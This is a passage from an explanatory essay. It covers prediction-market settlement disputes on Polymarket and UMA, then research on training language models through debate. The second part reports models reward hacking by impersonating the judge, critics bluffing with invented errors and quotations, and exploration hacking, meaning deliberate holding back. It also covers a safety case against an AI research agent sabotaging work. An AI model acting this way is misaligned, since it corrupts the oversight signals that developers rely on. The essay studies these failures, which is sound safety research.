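UMA required a simple majority at the time, so a quarter of the votes was not enough to win, and other voters must have backed "yes" too. *SoK* suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders visibly support a wrong answer. Votes are sealed, but holders can still show their support in the discussion beforehand. If some voters did follow the whale for this reason, they were responding to their incentives as the theory predicts, and those incentives led them to a false answer.

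Polymarket called the episode unprecedented and acknowledged that the market had settled against its users' expectations, but it paid no refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the company promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a recurrence.

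### What counts as a suit

A few months later, traders in a much larger market bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the jacket and trousers didn't match. Traders challenged proposals for both "yes" and "no", and the question went to a vote.

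PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that the vote result on 4 July was 93.25% for "no" and 5.44% for "yes". The market closed four days later after $242 million of trading. Losing traders accused UMA of manipulation, but Lambur said there was no evidence of collusion.

The minerals market had a correct answer, and the voters got it wrong. In the suit market, people who agreed about every detail of the outfit still disagreed about whether to call it a suit. The 93% majority is therefore weak evidence that "no" was right, particularly since voters had other ways to guess what the majority would say, which gave even those who privately thought it was a suit good reason to vote "no". The Defiant reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* quotes a Polymarket statement, made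 three days before the result, that "a consensus of credible reporting has not confirmed" a suit, although one of the company's own social media accounts had called the outfit one.

Traders made the same calculation. PolymarketGuide notes that "yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final period, and one large trader admitted to betting on how UMA would rule instead of on the facts, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. For such a trader, a market on an event has become a market on a judge's opinion, like Hubinger's market, except that this judge tries to guess what other judges will say.

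### Deadlines and definitions in 2026

The disputes of 2026 have mostly followed the pattern of the suit. One market, with about $85 million at issue, was on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no". Versions of the market with later deadlines had already settled as "yes", which suggests the argument was over what counted by the deadline. Polymarket had published a clarification on 1 June, after the deadline but before the vote. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* treats the clarification as a change of rules.

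Two weeks later, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran was in dispute. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine anonymous token holders controlled half of the voting power. In early December, a contract on whether wallets attributed to bitcoin's inventor had been active was in its final review, after traders had challenged two proposals to settle it as "yes" (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

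### How rare the disputes are

Disputes and token votes are rare. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events out of 140,582 on Polymarket, or 0.4%, in data that run to October 2025. A Polymarket spokeswoman says that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a token vote, according to *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. UMA reported in 2025 that 98% of the answers proposed to it are never disputed, and that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, usually because someone proposed an answer too early.

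UMA multiplies these figures to conclude that only 0.4% of proposed answers are challenged for accuracy. It then says that voters agree on 99.6% of the questions that reach a vote. This doesn't follow, because the 0.4% is a share of all proposals, most of which never reach a vote, and doesn't measure how voters split. The high rate of undisputed answers is good evidence that bonds and challenges work when the answer is obvious, but it is little evidence of how well the vote works, since UMA needs the vote only for disputed answers.

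Disputed markets also involve a lot of money. Those that Wen and colleagues identified had $972 million of trading in total. In April 2026, contested contracts accounted for more than $1 billion, according to Briefs (2026), which cites a Bloomberg analysis. By early June, Polymarket had logged over 1,150 disputed markets that year, more than in all of 2025.

Wen and colleagues also gave language models with web search the rules of 259 disputed markets that had since settled. The best model matched the final result 89.6% of the time. This suggests that most disputes have an answer that a careful outsider would also reach, though some of these markets settled on a second proposal without a vote, and the models may have made the same mistakes as the voters. The models were poor at predicting from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it; the best was right 57% of the time, compared with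 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mostly from confusing events rather than unclear wording. UMA's figure on timing fits this better than the famous cases do, but those cases may be famous because they depended on a single word.

### Changing the rules

UMA made its first changes in April 2025, the month after the minerals vote. It raised the required support from a majority to 65% and began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications in the voting app. It also warned voters not to rely on other people's comments, and let them read the newest comments first so early ones would have less influence.

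The higher threshold makes it harder for a minority to pass an answer but easier to block one. If the five largest wallets in *SoK*'s figures voted together, no answer could reach 65% without them. After four repeat votes, UMA can delete the question. According to PolymarketGuide, Polymarket can step in if repeated votes delay a market.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a list of people allowed to propose outcomes. The list began with 37 addresses, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). These belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy. Anyone can still challenge a proposal. UMA now lets Risk Labs extend the challenge period for proposals that an automated review flags, while a routine sports result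 can settle in as little as 15 minutes. These changes should prevent careless proposals, but they don't change the token holders' incentives.

Other changes avoid the vote entirely. Polymarket automatically settles its markets on short-term price movements, using average prices from a data service called Chainlink. According to PolymarketGuide, Polymarket's own staff decide the outcomes on its separate American platform. Its rival Kalshi also makes the final decision on all its markets, and told Barron's that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event. Kalshi's traders have to trust the company instead of anonymous token holders. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Barron's that neither company has worked out how to settle them properly.

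## What happens when models are trained on debate

Polymarket's traders and UMA's voters can read the rules and work out how to make money, but a language model doesn't have to understand the rules of a debate to be trained on it. The model makes many attempts, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This process, called *reinforcement learning*, reaches an honest equilibrium only if many small adjustments happen to lead there.

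Hudson's small networks learned from simulated outcomes, and Qiu and colleagues' models learned from a fixed set of scored answers. Debaters in training, by contrast, can keep trying new ways to persuade the judge, whether or not these make their answers more accurate.

### How training can miss the equilibrium

Suppose a solver hides a weak step in either the first or the second half of an argument, and a critic has time to check only one half. If the critic always checks the half where the flaw has most often been, the solver can put it in the other half every time. The critic then loses every round, although checking the first half every time would have caught half the flaws. In equilibrium, both would choose a half at random, but two models that keep adjusting to each other may cycle through strategies instead. Their average play may still approach equilibrium, as Fiez and colleagues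 describe, but a developer usually keeps the latest version of a model rather than an average of all its versions.

Training can also stop too early, since it can only reinforce what a model tries. A critic that never points out a certain kind of mistake is never rewarded for pointing it out. A model might even avoid some moves deliberately to keep training from making them habitual, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied models that started out holding back on some topics, and found that debate training improved them more slowly when the judge was weaker or the debates were longer.

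The judge's mistakes cause a different problem. If a debater can win by writing in capital letters, doing so is a best response, and a model that learns to do it has moved closer to an equilibrium of the game it is trained on. The theorems about honest equilibria don't rule this out, because they assume a better judge.

### Learning a game too large to write down

Game theorists measure how well a player learns by their *regret*, which is what the best single choice would have earned over all the rounds minus what the player earned. In a zero-sum game, if each player's regret per round shrinks towards zero, the players' average play approaches an equilibrium. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* whether debaters can reduce their regret in this way when they choose among all the statements they might make. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements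 of 1,000 bits, and standard methods would have to consider every one.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each debater can call on an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even that isn't enough, because no efficient method that relies on exact best replies has low regret in every large game. The critic who always checked the likelier half shows why: exact best replies are predictable. The remedy is to add random noise to the running totals before picking the best reply. With *N* possible statements, regret after *T* rounds then grows in proportion to

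√(*T* ln *N*).

For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements and a million debates, that is about 0.026 per debate, ignoring a constant factor, when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues found some support for adding noise in a small test. Two copies of GPT-3.5 read a passage and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a third copy judged without seeing the passage. The researchers randomly altered the scores that the debaters saw between rounds and made the debaters' choice of words more random. Over 100 questions, the judge picked the right answer more often with both kinds of noise than with neither, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers didn't train the models, so the result is little evidence about whether training would converge.

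The debaters in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) have to find out what the judge will reward, which the oracle already knows. They know only a range of rules the judge might follow, see one verdict per question, and never learn the true answer.

In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to the bridge, the owner asks every day whether it is safe. A proposer answers yes or no and shows the judge either the load test or the photographs. One of these leads the judge to the true answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer shows the other, the judge believes the responder. The debaters don't know which evidence has which effect.

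If the responder always disagrees, the proposer soon learns to give the true answer with the decisive evidence. There are four combinations of answer and evidence, and the proposer tries an average of 1.5 losing ones before it finds the one that wins. But the responder might instead aim to minimize its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer already has the true answer and the decisive evidence, and the responder loses every day whatever it says. All strategies are equally good by that standard, including always agreeing. If the responder always agrees and the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak evidence, the wrong answer wins every day. So Lechner and colleagues recommend that the responder minimize regret, which ignores debates it could not have won.

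The paper also gives an example in which debaters with this better goal can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. This doesn't show that competition has to fail. On all but one question, the proposer can't avoid losing about half its debates. A proposer that guesses at random on the remaining question also loses half of those debates, so it meets the same worst-case standard, even though a single verdict would have taught it the answer.

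A more worrying result is that a judge's mistakes can cause debaters to make even more mistakes than the judge does. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is correct, however many questions they face. If *k* verdicts are wrong on average, they make at least 1.5*k* mistakes. On harder problems, where it takes *d* mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the answers and *k* of them are wrong, the learner makes about *k* mistakes plus some smaller terms. These are worst cases, but the judges in the experiments below make a lot of mistakes.

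### A safety case that depends on convergence

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company would train the agent on debate and keep training it while using it.

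The first claim in the argument is that training has reached an approximate *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. The second is that the agent is nearly always right in any such equilibrium. The proofs about debate support only the second claim, and the company can't use them unless the first also holds.

Developers can observe something closer to a *local equilibrium*, in which small changes to the models no longer raise their rewards. Buhl and colleagues argue that a local equilibrium is also a global one, citing how quickly computers can solve Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table, but they acknowledge that debates don't fit in one. They think exploration hacking is the main remaining danger, though they call this "mostly a hunch". They describe the lack of any reliable guarantee against it as "a major gap".

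To close the gap, Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, freezing the first debater and continuing to train the second. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, that debater probably wasn't holding back. This assumes the second debater isn't holding back either. A guarantee of thorough exploration helps only if the judge is reliable, because a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

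### A critic in the training loop

In the first attempts to train debaters, each debater defended an assigned answer to a multiple-choice question about a story. An attempt in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then reported a gain of about 4%. But a developer who trains a model on debate mostly wants the model's own answers to improve, and debates with assigned answers don't show whether they do.

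In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model acts as the judge. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team froze so that it never learned from the debates. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

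The same model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both could reason privately first. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

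| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth, a gain of only two percentage points. The team's 99.9% confidence that the gain is real is too high because their estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

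The difference after the peak is more important, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the impersonation did not appear.

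Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. So hacking that appeared early without a critic might have taken longer to appear with one.

Judge hacking also generalizes to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Models trained on true answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones, and the gap widened when the team removed four fifths of the training data. Models trained on the judge's opinion had a much smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to hack the judge in general from a few problems where hacking works.

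### Had the debaters reached an equilibrium?

The win rate can stay steady while both players are still changing at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues matched solvers from each stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Later solvers did better against a given critic until training was about 40% complete, and later critics did better against a given solver until about 25%. After that, there was no consistent trend or clear cycling.

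The opponents in this test were only 5% of the training run apart, so it could have missed a slow cycle. It is also evidence only of a local equilibrium, while the safety case requires a global one. Another experiment suggests that the critic could have performed better than it did. The team froze the solver and rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and the critic learned to do this fairly well. When the team instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have responded too little or too erratically to the critic's arguments for the critic to learn from them.

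### An accurate solver and a lying critic

The result was also not a truthful equilibrium in the sense of everyone being honest. The critic always gains whatever the solver loses, so when the solver is right, the critic's best response is to mislead the judge. In most runs, the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack.

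In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that a critic that sometimes lies is not a problem in principle. In their view, only the solver has to be honest, because after training the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic's part. They see the critic as part of the test the solver has to pass, and compare it to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

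In some runs, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, but the rewards could override even this instruction. At first the solver made inexplicable leaps in its reasoning, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about a fifth of the training, it had learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy later peaked at about the usual level. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge remained more reliable with one.

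When the critic was prompted to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict, training did not stop it from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as in other debates. Kenton and colleagues call these tests mild because a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They propose starting debate training before a model has any hidden aim, because two models that already shared one could agree to fool the judge.

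### Keeping the critic from winning everything

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it speaks, while the solver has to prepare for any criticism. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and rules, debate training will teach the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

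Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Critics still used bold type and capital letters, and complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording. Against a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question.

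Letting the solver reply to the critique helped this weaker judge but not the normal one. The weaker judge's verdicts were most reliable with a critique and a reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. When the solver could reply, its accuracy with the weaker judge nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. However, the replies also contained accusations and words in capital letters.

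Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, that solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains part of the difference. Wells and colleagues used problems that were mostly ones their model could already solve and their judge could already grade, so they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to leave it room to improve.

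A solver can improve even while its critic deceives the judge, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, so that the judge accepts only 20% of correct ones and 5% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded. If the critic wins every time, correct solutions get no more reward than incorrect ones, which would explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

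### A prover that barely moved

In prover-estimator debate, one model makes claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The format was meant to deal with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that developers can train models on it with any standard method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper does not show that the methods used to train language models converge to one.

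Guan and Hou trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on debates about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Larger commercial models judged the claims at the end of the debates. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep up with the prover, as the theory requires.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's supporting claims had little relevance to its main claim, and the estimator gave everything a probability of about 50%.

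Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn through training, and say that it is "not merely due to insufficient scale". This is hard to accept given the limitations they list, which include small models, shallow debates, and no test for obfuscated arguments. The smallest prover had at most 20 updates, because it trained for up to 100 batches and was updated in only one of every five. The largest took four days to train for 120 batches.

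The rewards also differed from the protocol's. The estimator learned to match the judging models' verdicts under the Brier rule, whereas in the theory it minimizes the prover's winnings. Guan and Hou write in their summary that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled on uninformative equilibria, but the prover barely changed, so it did not learn to exploit anything. A simpler reading is that the models weren't able to play the game. A prover has to be able to break a claim into relevant parts before training can teach it which parts to choose, and this prover often couldn't. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol.

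The later protocol by Li and colleagues may be easier to learn, because its second debater only has to run a calculation and draw a claim at random. The first debater therefore doesn't need a well-trained opponent, but it would still have to learn to break claims into relevant parts.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so some researchers imitate them by generating many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. The research group Arcadia Alignment (Gould and colleagues, 2026) used this method to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving the critic. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them.

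If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in solution *a* after reading critique *c*, the ideal choice is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)].

Suppose the judge's rating of one solution falls from 90% to 30% after the judge reads the most damaging critique of it, while the rating of another falls from 70% to 60%. The critiques make the second solution win instead of the first. If the first contains a mistake that the judge had missed, the critic has prevented it from being chosen.

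On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, choosing the judge's favorite solution without a critic improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a reply made things worse, and giving the solver more time to think helped more than the debate did.

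Improving the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three. The method would have missed a small effect, because it covered only 28 questions and its estimates became noisier as the critic improved. Even so, the result seems to conflict with DeepMind's, where early runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with none. This may be because a solver choosing among 20 attempts can't search as far for ways around a fixed critic as one that trains for thousands of debates. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might start to matter once the solver learns to exploit the original one.

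### Judges that can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also did no training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They asked whether a critic would help a judge give more accurate rewards, which debate training depends on. Their critic decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for that view, whereas DeepMind's critic always got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The table shows how many percentage points the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones changed when it heard a critic as well as the solver. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones.

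| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge relied on the critic's word and did less checking of its own. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because accepting a wrong answer during training rewards the model for faulty reasoning. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

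Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability.

DeepMind's main experiment fits this pattern. Its judge could solve two thirds of the problems, not far below the solver's best accuracy, so it could often check a critic's claim. The critic learned to bluff when the judge was weakened and could no longer do this. The critic also had to fit its case into a few sentences, and the models were capable enough to learn from the game, unlike Guan and Hou's. But these results suggest that critics can most easily mislead a judge that is much weaker than the debaters, which is the situation where debate is supposed to help most.

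The successful experiments also left out the process that in theory helps a weak judge, in which the debaters narrow a dispute step by step to a claim the judge can check. In DeepMind's debates, the critic spoke once and the judge had to decide whether the solver's final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer may still be correct even when the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the problem alone.

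Nearly all these experiments used mathematics, programming, puzzles or reading tests, because researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether a judge is being fooled. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is any good, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder there to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on such questions and using answers from a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. That would measure how far debate moves a small model towards the stronger model's answers, which could be wrong on the same questions as the judge's.
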